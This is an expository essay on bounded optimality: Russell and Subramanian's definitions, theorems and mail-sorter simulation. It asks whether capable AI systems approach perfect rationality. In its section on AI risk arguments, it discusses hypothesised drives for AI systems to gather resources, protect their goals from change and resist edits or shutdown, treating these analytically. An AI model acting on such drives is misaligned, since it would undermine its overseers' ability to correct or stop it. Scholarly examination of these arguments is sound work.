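# Bounded optimality as the limit that increasingly capable agents approach

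## Perfect rationality, its costs, and what risk arguments take from it

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents that have limited time and memory for thinking. An agent here is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a chess computer or a mail-sorting machine. An artificial agent consists of a machine with a fixed speed and memory, and a program that runs on it. The agent is bounded-optimal if, in the environments it faces, its program scores at least as well as any other program the machine could run. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian formally defined bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and proposed it as the goal of artificial intelligence research.

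Bounded optimality was proposed as a replacement for perfect rationality, the classical standard in economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given the information it has received, and takes no time to choose. No such agent exists outside trivial environments. Yet much of the case that advanced AI systems could be dangerous draws on the theory of perfectly rational agents. According to this argument, AI systems will behave more like these agents as they grow more capable, and will therefore gather resources and resist changes to their goals. If capable systems approach some other standard instead, the argument needs to be checked again under that standard.

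### Expected utility and the money pump

Expected utility is a way of ranking gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates it with two. In the first gamble a player loses €10 with probability 1/2 and wins €20 with probability 1/2. In the second the amounts are the same, but the chance of losing is 2/3 and the chance of winning 1/3. If the player's utility is simply the number of euros, the first gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and the second ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so she takes the first. Utility need not follow money, though. Another player might dread losing so much that he puts the loss at −30 and the win at 20. For him the first gamble comes to −5 and the second to about −13, and if he may walk away (utility 0) he does. Both players maximize expected utility; they want different things. In general, a gamble P that yields outcome $x_i$ with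 probability $p_i$ has the value

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where u is the agent's utility function.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that numerical utilities need not be assumed at the start. They began with preferences between gambles and set conditions on them, called axioms, which are usually counted as four. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as having B for certain, which rules out outcomes infinitely better than others. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. For example, someone who prefers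 tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem does not specify how the agent arrives at this ranking, and an agent's behaviour can maximize expected utility without the agent calculating it. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a fielder moves so as to keep the angle to a flying ball within a certain range and reaches the spot where it lands without ever computing its path.

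The best-known argument that preferences should obey the axioms is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) illustrates in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a scholar in 1955 who holds a contract as full professor at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professor at $5,500 and an assistant professor at $6,000. The scholar prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up brings prestige for only a little less pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because there the difference in pay is large. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. For a $20 bribe, the dean lets him swap full for assistant. He pays another $20 to swap assistant for associate, and a third $20 to swap associate for full. He now holds his original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

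A scholar who knows the whole sequence beforehand can avoid the loss. He reasons backwards: at the third offer he would pay to become full professor again, so accepting the second offer amounts to paying for the post he started with. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he stops after one trade. Gustafsson answers with a rearranged set of offers. The dean first asks for money to leave the scholar's contract alone for good. If the scholar refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. At the last offer, the scholar would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. He foresees this, so he would take the associate post at the second offer. Foreseeing that as well leads him to pay at the first offer, although he could have kept his contract for nothing by turning down everything.

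Gustafsson finds money-pump arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but has only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity. Arguments of this type are called coherence arguments, and their force is disputed. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* holds that money pumps work only on substantive assumptions, at least one of which is probably false. Money-pump stories also leave out the computation an agent must do to reason backwards through a tree of offers.

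### What it costs to find the best action

The lecture notes illustrate how far real agents are from perfect rationality with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. The person is able to say those numbers, and their correctness follows from arithmetic the person already knows. A perfectly rational agent would say them at once and collect the money, but almost nobody can. Similarly, two perfectly rational players who cared only about winning would never play out a game of chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, so one player would resign, or they would agree to a draw, before the first move.

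Leonard Savage built one of the standard versions of expected-utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worried that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

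Perfect rationality can require too much memory as well as too much time. Without simplifying assumptions, an agent with beliefs and preferences about only 50 logically independent propositions must store a probability and a utility for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, which is more than two quadrillion numbers. When some propositions have no bearing on others, designers can greatly reduce this number by using a network that records only which propositions bear on which. But in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz, then working on medical decision systems at Stanford, pointed out that inference in such networks is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves every instance without the running time exploding as the network grows. Medical applications often need networks for which inference is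 this difficult.

The time an agent takes to find the best action is part of the problem it faces, because an action that was right for the situation an hour ago may be wrong now.

### From satisficing to the best program

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who introduced the term "bounded rationality", proposed that real decision makers satisfice, which is simpler than maximizing. They set an aspiration level, look through the options, and take one that meets it. A person selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a certain sum. Satisficing describes a good deal of human behaviour, but Russell and Subramanian thought it incomplete as a guide to designing agents. Simon's followers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they kept the agent's basic design fixed and didn't ask whether a different one would do better.

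The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Horvitz's 1987 paper put this in a form an engineer could graph and called it "bounded optimality". In his sense, a system is boundedly optimal if it picks the available reasoning strategy whose benefits most exceed the losses caused by the reasoning itself. His example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit that must estimate the probability of some condition before it decides on an expensive treatment. One strategy, random simulation, gives a more precise estimate the longer it runs. But the patient is gasping for breath, and a physician has specified in advance how fast an answer loses value with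 delay. The value of the estimate multiplied by this discount rises, peaks and then falls. The system should stop at the peak, even though more computing would still sharpen the estimate. A second strategy leaves the less important dependencies out of the model, so it does better than simulation early on and worse later. Simulation is the better choice under the original discount, but when the patient's oxygen supply becomes critical, the discount steepens and the cruder strategy becomes the right one.

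Horvitz also concluded that if a system has this property, and the value of its reasoning changes continuously with the resources available to it, then its answers approach the quality of perfectly rational ones as those resources approach what a complete analysis requires. The argument rests on the assumptions that the problem stays fixed while the resources grow and that the complete analysis is within reach.

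Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality, which chess helps to distinguish. Perfect rationality would mean always making the move with the best expected result, even as the clock runs. Calculative rationality is weaker, requiring only that the program eventually return the move that was right when it began computing. A program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would still be searching when its time ran out, so it would lose every tournament game even though each move it computes is correct for the position.

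Metalevel rationality is what Good called type II rationality. For each move, a metalevel rational chess player carries out whichever sequence of computations yields the best choice, after accounting for the time used. But selecting that sequence also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Adding another layer of computation to make the selection more efficient would start a regress, and Horvitz expected that designers would have to cut it off with limits found by experience or rule of thumb. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks, work in practice, but there is no reason to suppose that they are the best possible.

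Bounded optimality optimizes the whole program across all the situations it will meet, rather than each decision separately. The program's score therefore reflects all the time it spends deliberating, and deciding how to deliberate, because that time delays its actions. The machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them attains the standard. This is an advantage over perfect rationality, which in most environments no program attains. Horvitz had been working toward a similar idea, and his web page *Bounded optimality* describes the aim as optimizing a system's expected utility over a sequence of challenges, given its hardware.

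Doyle (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Bounded Rationality*, thought a single right theory unlikely because the ideal of perfect rationality can be weakened in so many ways. Bounded optimality partly answers this objection. Once a designer has fixed the machine, the environments and the scoring, what counts as best is settled. But the designer still has to choose the machine, and two people who draw the line between hardware and program differently will get different optimal agents.

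Russell and Subramanian also suspected, though they acknowledged they had not proved it, that designs made for calculative rationality may be poor starting points in the search for bounded-optimal ones. If so, the best program for a machine with limited computing power could be quite unlike one that computes expected utility under time pressure.

### Five properties that risk arguments use

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the risk argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He started from a system that can improve itself. In a 2008 talk on the same subject, he imagined a chess-playing system that should also play checkers. Before each action, it has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function can encode the weights. From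 there he argued that self-improving systems will come to approximate the rational agents of economic theory, and that this will affect how they treat their own goals.

This argument and its relatives use five properties, which carry the same letters from here on.

(a) Consistent preferences over outcomes. The agent ranks the ways the world could turn out, and a single utility function can represent the ranking.

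(b) The agent plans toward those outcomes in different situations, including ones it has not met before, and finds suitable means in each.

(c) The agent pursues instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with nearly any final goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which summarizes Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists time, space, matter, free energy and better technology among them.

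(d) A system that can modify itself has a reason to prevent changes to its goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, it predicts that a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer of them. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions.

(e) The agent has no exploitable losses. Nobody can lead it through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off, as the dean did with the scholar. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the general pattern that an agent either behaves consistently in some specified way or suffers some specified penalty.

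Coherence arguments derive (a) from (e), since an agent that avoids pointless losses must have preferences that a utility function can represent. The other three properties need further assumptions, because the axioms constrain only preferences held at one time and do not cover foresight or a system's model of itself. Thinking takes no time or memory for a perfectly rational agent, so it plans in every situation, notices whenever resources would help, and foresees what a change to its goals would bring about. An agent running on a finite machine has to spend time or memory on each of these, and the best program for that machine might omit some of them.

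In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function belongs to the designer, who uses it to score the agent from outside. The agent may contain a representation of that function, but the definition of bounded optimality does not require one. A program can therefore be the best possible by the designer's measure and still have no goal of its own that it could pursue in a new setting or defend against change.

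As AI systems become more capable, do they approach perfect rationality or the best program that a limited machine can run? If they approach the best program, do properties (a) to (e) hold for it?

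## The definition of the best program and what was proved about it

Whether properties (a) to (e) hold for the best program on a limited machine depends on what "best" means. To define it, Russell and Subramanian first describe an agent purely by its behaviour, then add the world it acts in and the designer's way of scoring it, and finally ask which behaviours a given machine can produce. For a small family of tasks, they also prove which program is best and show how a designer can find it.

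### From behaviour to a score

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives one percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, and performs one action. The agent function f takes the history of percepts up to time t and returns the action at time t:

$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

Here $\mathbf{O}^t$ is the set of possible percept histories up to t and $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of actions. One of the actions is to do nothing, which is how the agent function represents thinking time. If a chess player thinks for forty seconds and then moves a knight, her agent function returns the null action for forty seconds and then the knight move, so a faster player who makes the same moves has a different agent function.

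An environment E consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two functions. The transition function gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action. The perceptual filter gives the percept the agent receives in each state, and it can leave things out, as when a card player sees only her own hand. Together, f and E determine the whole history of what happens, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E). Their environments are deterministic, though they say none of the results depends significantly on this.

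The designer's utility function U assigns a number to each complete history. The value of an agent function in one environment is therefore

$$V(f, E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

A designer rarely knows exactly which environment the agent will meet. She can give each environment in a set $\mathbf{E}$ a probability p(E) and take the average:

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

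So far nothing limits the agent. The limits come from the machine M, which runs a program l one time step at a time. In each step M takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

$$(i_{t+1},\, a_t) = M(l,\, i_t,\, o_t)$$

Here $i_t$, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the internal state, the percept and the action at step t, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that M can run. Running a program l on M from the first step onward produces an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian call Agent(l, M). Often the program has not reached a decision when a step ends, so the action for that step is null. Because of this delay, the action that follows a percept may be a response to something the agent perceived much earlier.

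Many agent functions have no program behind them. The ones that do make up the feasible set:

$$\mathit{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \mathit{Agent}(l, M) \}$$

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but feasible only if some program on the given machine returns it at the right time. Someone who takes half an hour to factor 82,717 with pencil and paper has computed the answer, but an agent function that outputs the factors within ten seconds is not feasible for that person.

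### Two maxima

With these pieces in place, the two standards of rationality take one line each. Definition 5 says that a perfectly rational agent for a set of environments has the agent function

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{f}\, V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Definition 6 says that a bounded-optimal agent with machine M has the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}\, V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

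where V(l, M, $\mathbf{E}$) is the value of the agent function that l produces on M. The environments and the utility function are the same in both. In Definition 5 the maximum runs over all agent functions, whether or not anything could produce them, and M does not appear. In Definition 6 it runs over programs. Since every program produces some agent function, the best program can never score higher than $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$, and it scores equally high only when one of the top-scoring functions is feasible.

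Russell and Subramanian illustrate the gap with a personal computer playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. In this example, $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the agent function that earns the most points on average, and they claim that no possible program implements it. A program that searches exhaustively, for example, makes no move until long after its time has run out and the game is over.

Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Most of them do not play legal chess. At least one of the rest has the highest expected score under tournament conditions, and any program with that score qualifies as $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$. The definition does not provide a way to find such a program, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to have identified one.

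Bounded optimality looks for the best program rather than the best action, which changes what one can say about a single decision. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argues that "rational action" has no meaning for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration of the system does best on average over the decisions it will face. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, find a parallel in statistical prediction. A perfectly rational predictor gives the best guess for each input separately, but a learner restricted to one family of formulas, such as straight lines, must use the formula with the lowest average error, which may be off for many individual inputs. Their learner is limited in what its formulas can express, whereas Russell and Subramanian's machines are limited in speed and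 memory. In both cases, an optimal system can make individual choices that are wrong, because correcting them would make its other choices worse by more.

The designer's utility function U enters both definitions only through V, so neither the machine nor the program has to contain it.

### Programs for three kinds of time pressure

Nobody could prove which chess program is best, so Russell and Subramanian turned to much simpler tasks. They specify the environment, the utility function, and the class of machines, then give a method of constructing programs and prove that it yields the best one. This resembles optimal control theory, which engineers use to design controllers for factories and vehicles. But control theorists treat the controller as if it responded instantly, while Russell and Subramanian focus on the time it takes to respond.

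The tasks are episodic. Each episode begins with one problem and ends with one action, after which the environment resets to a new problem drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Total utility is the sum over episodes, so a program with higher average utility per episode does better overall, and the designer can treat each episode as a separate decision. The paper's running example is an automated mail sorter. A camera photographs the address on a letter, the machine works out the postcode and sends the letter to a bin, and then the next letter arrives.

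The designer has a stock of n decision procedures, or rules. Rule $r_i$ takes the problem as input and recommends an action after running for time $t_i$. Its quality $q_i$ is the expected utility of taking that action at the start of an episode. A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order on the same input. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

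Theorem 1 covers a fixed deadline, where an action has the same value at any time before the deadline and no value after it. The best program is then the single rule with the highest quality among those that can finish in time. The proof is that a list of rules scores the quality of the best rule it completes before the deadline, and no list can complete a rule that would be too slow by itself.

Theorem 2 covers a fixed cost c for each unit of time, as when someone consults a lawyer or keeps a taxi waiting. The best program is again the single rule with the largest value of $q_i - c\,t_i$. A longer list would incur the time cost of all its rules but use the answer of only one. Russell and Subramanian add that a constant cost can only be an approximation over short periods, because utilities have a finite range and the costs cannot accumulate forever.

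Lists become useful when the deadline is uncertain. The time between letters varies, for instance, so the sorter doesn't know how long it has for each one. Let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t, and suppose that a signal announces it just in time for the machine to act. A quick rule at the front of the list provides an answer in case the deadline comes early. A slower and better rule behind it can improve on that answer if there is time. The value of a list s of m rules is

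$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i) \right] Q_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time at which the i-th rule on the list finishes and $Q_i$ is the best quality among the first i. The bracket gives the probability that the deadline falls after the i-th rule has finished and before the next one has. For the last rule, $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1.

To narrow the search for the best list, Russell and Subramanian show that at least one optimal list has its rules in order of increasing quality. If a worse rule came after a better one, the machine would never use the worse rule's answer, and running it would only delay any later rules, so the designer can delete it without loss. The designer can also delete a slow rule that comes before a faster one of equal or higher quality. Adding a better rule at the end never makes the list worse, because an interrupted machine still has its earlier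 answers.

Once the order is settled, each rule is either on the list or off it, which leaves $2^n$ possible lists. For 40 rules that is about a trillion. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem out of stored solutions to smaller ones, avoids checking them all. Number the rules by rising quality and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any list that ends with $r_i$ finishing at time t. Then

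$$S(i, t) = \max_{k < i} \left[ S(k,\, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\,(1 - P_d(t)) \right]$$

Here k is the rule just before $r_i$ on the list. If there is no earlier rule, k = 0, and the quality and value are zero. Adding $r_i$ raises the quality of the machine's answer from $q_k$ to $q_i$, but only if the deadline comes after t, which has probability $1 - P_d(t)$. The designer fills in a table of these values and picks the largest value in the row for the highest-quality rule.

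According to Theorem 3, this method finds an optimal list in time $O(n^2 L)$, where L is the sum of all the running times. The table has n rows and L columns, and each entry requires comparing at most n earlier rules. With 40 rules that take 1 to 40 time steps, L is 820, so this is roughly 1.3 million operations. A weakness is that measuring time in steps half as long doubles L and therefore the work. Rounding the times gives good approximations faster. John Binder showed in 1994 that finding an exact answer takes exponentially many queries in the worst case if an algorithm can access the deadline distribution only by querying its value at one time after another.

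The problem is easier for some distributions of the deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval longer than L, Theorem 4 gives a method that takes time $O(n^2)$. If the interval is shorter than L, some lists contain rules that can never finish, and the method of Theorem 5 takes $O(n^3)$. For exponential distributions, under which the chance of an interruption in the next second doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running, Theorem 6 gives a method that takes $O(n^2)$.

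### Three rules and ten seconds

The paper includes an example that can be worked out by hand. Rule $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of the list $r_1r_2r_3$, and the same formula gives the values of the other six lists with rules in order of increasing quality.

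| List | Rules finish at (seconds) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | **0.25** |
| $r_3$ | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| $r_1r_2$ | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | **0.25** |
| $r_1r_3$ | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| $r_2r_3$ | 5, 12 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 | **0.25** |
| $r_1r_2r_3$ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 | **0.25** |

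With the list $r_1r_2$, the machine has no answer for the first two seconds. From second 2 to second 7 it has the answer from $r_1$, and the deadline falls in that period with probability 0.5. After second 7 it has the answer from $r_2$, and the deadline falls in that period with probability 0.3.

The dynamic-programming table gives the same number. S(1, 2) is 0.16, the value of running $r_1$ alone. To find S(2, 7), the designer compares two options. Running $r_2$ after $r_1$ gives 0.16 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.25, while doing nothing until second 2 and then running $r_2$ gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. She keeps the larger value, so S(2, 7) is 0.25.

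Four lists share the highest value. Two of them end with $r_3$, which has no effect there because it can never finish before the last possible deadline. The other two, $r_2$ and $r_1r_2$, produce different results. With $r_2$ alone, the machine returns no answer in half of all episodes and an answer of quality 0.5 in the other half. With $r_1r_2$, it returns no answer in only a fifth of episodes, but it reaches the better answer in only 30 per cent of all episodes. Both programs are bounded-optimal by Definition 6, so an observer who knew the machine, the environment and the utility function could not predict which of the two the agent was running.

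Hüllermeier and colleagues describe the optimal program as one whose expected utility is higher than that of any other. Taken literally, that description would leave this machine with no bounded-optimal program, though their formula, like the original, accepts any program that reaches the maximum. Russell more carefully refers to one program "or some small equivalent class" of programs.

The tie occurs because the quality of each rule is exactly a tenth of its running time in seconds. Putting $r_1$ before $r_2$ provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the five seconds that $r_2$ runs, but it delays an answer of quality 0.5 by two seconds, so the gain equals the loss. If $r_1$ had quality 0.3, the list $r_1r_2$ would be worth 0.30, and $r_2$ alone would be worth 0.25. Exact ties would be rare with real rules, but near-ties arise easily, and then a small error in the measured qualities can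 change which program ranks first.

A perfectly rational agent in the same environment would do far better. The recommendation of $r_3$ depends only on the problem at the start of the episode, so some agent function acts on it immediately and scores 0.7. The best program for the machine scores 0.25, and the difference is due entirely to running time.

In the example, the designer calculates expected utilities once, when she fills in the table. The resulting program is a list such as "run $r_1$, then $r_2$", which contains no deadline probabilities or utilities. It doesn't need the rules' qualities either, because the list is sorted so that the latest finished answer is always the best so far, and the machine can act on that one. The theorems treat each rule as a black box with a running time and a quality, so a rule could be a lookup table or could itself compare expected utilities.

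### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian simulated the mail sorter to see how much an optimized list could gain in a more realistic task. An existing sorting system used a single neural network on a chip. They asked whether a list of networks would do better on the same hardware.

A letter earns 1 if it reaches the correct bin and 0 if it reaches the wrong one. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time and earns a fixed amount, at least as much as a wrong delivery. The stock of rules consists of this rejection rule and 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assume that a network running for $t$ seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. Accuracy therefore rises quickly and then levels off, from about 59 per cent for a one-second network to 83 per cent for two seconds and 99 per cent for five.

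The comparison covered four programs: the bounded-optimal list, the best single network, and two that followed rules of thumb an engineer might use. One rule picks the network that finishes before the next letter arrives in 50 per cent of cases, and the other picks the network that does so in 90 per cent. All four programs could fall back on rejecting a letter. The score combined accuracy, rejection rate and sorting speed, and was measured per second.

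Both the optimal list and the best single network did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the list scored about 7 per cent higher, with no extra computing power. When letters came more slowly than about one every seven seconds, the list did better because it rejected fewer letters, since a short network at the front almost always finished in time to give some answer. The rules of thumb were less reliable. The 50 per cent rule kept up with the best single network only when letters arrived at least every two seconds, and fell far behind when the average gap exceeded five seconds. The 90 per cent rule did badly with gaps of three seconds or less and caught up when they were longer than four. Russell and Subramanian attribute the recovery to the accuracy curve, which is so flat beyond six seconds that the choice among the slower networks hardly matters.

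In a second test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between arrivals at 20 seconds and varied how irregular the arrivals were. The optimal list was largely unaffected, but the best single network performed worse as the arrivals became more irregular. They suggest from this result that a bounded agent in an unpredictable world should probably have several default behaviours of increasing sophistication.

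The 7 per cent gain comes from one simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, and real networks would give a different figure. But the best list can never score lower than the best single network, because a single network is a list with one entry.

### Learning the rules

The first six theorems assume that the designer already has the rules and knows their qualities. Theorem 7 covers the case where a learning algorithm has to produce the rules from training episodes. It draws on a 1992 result by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie on agnostic learning, which is learning that assumes nothing about what the correct rule looks like. The algorithm searches for the best rule in a given finite class, with no guarantee about rules outside it.

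For each possible running time, the algorithm learns one rule and estimates its quality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule is within ε of the best rule with that running time. With probability at least 1 − $\delta_q$, the estimate of its quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. The designer then applies the earlier methods to the learned rules and their estimated qualities. By Theorem 7, the resulting program l then satisfies

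$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - \epsilon - 2\epsilon_q$$

If the optimal program has m rules, the chance that this fails is less than $m(\delta + \delta_q)$. Suppose the optimal program has five rules. If the learned rules are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01, each with a failure probability of 0.001, then the learned program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04, with probability above 99 per cent.

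The proof first replaces every rule in the optimal list with the learned rule that has the same running time. This lowers the list's value by at most ε, because that value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. But the designer chooses the list with the highest estimated value, which may be a different one. She may overrate the list she picks by $\epsilon_q$ and underrate the list built in the first step by the same amount, which accounts for the $2\epsilon_q$.

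One step in the proof, which counts only m rules, seems insufficiently justified. The estimates have to be right for the rules that end up in the designer's list, whose running times may differ from those of the rules in $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$. It would be safer to count every rule for which the algorithm made an estimate. This lowers the stated confidence but leaves the bound unchanged.

Theorem 7 also requires the class of rules to be agnostically learnable, which Kearns, Schapire and Sellie had shown for only some classes, and the designer to know the running times and the deadline distribution. The number of training episodes needed grows only polynomially as the errors shrink. With enough training, the value of the learned program therefore approaches that of the best program for this machine, but not that of $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$, which it cannot reach however much data the algorithm gets.

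### What the proofs leave out

The restriction to episodes excludes most of the behavior that risk arguments concern. The environment resets after each action, so the next problem does not depend on what the agent did. A mail sorter gains nothing from collecting something now to help with later letters, so instrumental subgoals have no value to it. It cannot plan over several actions either, since only one action counts in each episode. The theorems therefore give no evidence for or against properties (b) and (c) in the best programs for richer environments. Russell and Subramanian suggested delayed rewards as a topic for later work, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once designers consider a larger space of programs.

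The paper also simplifies by treating the rules as black boxes. Each rule runs without using the results of earlier rules, whereas a person who has a rough answer usually refines it. The paper also leaves out deadlines that come without warning, such as when a scientist who keeps polishing a paper risks having someone else publish first.

The definition is much more general than the theorems, but it leaves the designer with a hard problem. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design but notes that it makes the designer, rather than the agent, responsible for rationality. Finding the best program is usually intractable, and even a designer who found it might be unable to prove it was the best. He also sees no obvious way to decide which problems the agent should expect to face, and Definition 6 identifies a program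 only after someone has supplied the probabilities p(E).

Das illustrates this with Mary, who has to make a hundred predictions about whether some quantity will be 0 or 1. She learns the right answer after each guess and earns a point if she was correct. Decision theory recommends that she start with a probability distribution over the possible patterns and update it after each answer, but the full calculation takes too much computation. Several learning methods need less computation, but none is clearly better than the others across different domains. Once somebody fixes how likely each kind of pattern is, Definition 6 singles out a best method for Mary's computer. Das objects that in practice nobody knows those probabilities.

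He adds that a general-purpose agent has to divide its resources among many tasks. An agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets may be bounded-optimal for the whole set of tasks and still do worse on each one than a program that used the entire machine for that task. This makes bounded optimality difficult to test from outside, because a defender can explain almost any mistake on one task as the result of saving resources for another, unless the resources and the full range of tasks are known.

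The formal results are weakest on learning. In Theorem 7, a learning algorithm outside the agent produces the finished program beforehand. Russell and Subramanian regarded agents that learn while they act as one of the most interesting open questions. They expected that if the program is too small for its environment, no single configuration will stay optimal for long, so the agent will have to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. This complicates property (d), the idea that a system protects its goals from change. The agent could in principle rewrite its methods and keep its goal, but only if its program represents the goal separately from the methods, which Definition 6 does not require.

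Finally, the definition separates the agent from its environment, which affects the agent only by sending it percepts. The machine runs the same program at every step. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposed a measure of intelligence without this separation, for agents that the environment computes and can modify. In the 1995 framework, nobody can edit the program or switch off the machine, so an agent has nothing to gain from resisting edits or shutdown.

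## Whether more computing power leads to perfect rationality

Whether increasingly capable agents approach bounded optimality or perfect rationality depends on which of the program, the machine, and the task change. The best program for a mail sorter, for example, is best only for a particular chip and stream of letters. Engineers usually improve the program, buy faster chips, and give those chips harder work. If only the program improves, bounded optimality is the limit almost by definition. If the machine gets faster while the task stays the same, the best program can come very close to perfect rationality. If the task grows along with the machine, the gap between the best program and perfect rationality may never shrink.

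### Better programs on the same machine

A fixed machine can run only finitely many programs, so a designer who keeps replacing her program with a better one must eventually stop. Her final program can be no better than $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$, which in most environments falls short of perfect rationality.

She may also stop well below $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$. If she tries only small changes, she can end up with a program that no small change improves, even though a completely different one would score higher. Theorem 7 shows how to get close to the optimum in some episodic tasks. For more ambitious tasks, the definition implies only that the bounded optimum is an upper limit.

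### A faster machine on the same task

The three-rule example can be run again on a machine that is k times as fast. The rules keep their qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but they now take 2/k, 5/k and 7/k seconds. The deadline is still equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. The chance that $r_3$ finishes before it is 1 − 0.7/k, so running $r_3$ alone is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.7/k), or 0.7 − 0.49/k. By the same calculation, $r_2$ alone is worth 0.5 − 0.25/k. At speeds of 1 or more, no list beats the better of these two, so the value of the best program is

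$$V_{\mathrm{best}}(k) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.25/k & \text{for } 1 \le k \le 1.2 \\ 0.7 - 0.49/k & \text{for } k \ge 1.2 \end{cases}$$

| Speed k | $r_2$ alone | $r_3$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.250** | 0.210 |
| 1.2 | **0.292** | **0.292** |
| 2 | 0.375 | **0.455** |
| 4 | 0.438 | **0.578** |
| 10 | 0.475 | **0.651** |
| 100 | 0.498 | **0.695** |

When the machine becomes 20 per cent faster, $r_3$ replaces $r_2$ as the best program. Below that speed, the wait for $r_3$ lowers the score more than its better answer raises it. An agent that kept running $r_2$ after its machine doubled in speed would score 0.375 when it could have scored 0.455. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) raises this problem for long-lived agents. Computing may become cheaper during their lifetimes, so they have to keep adjusting how much of it they use.

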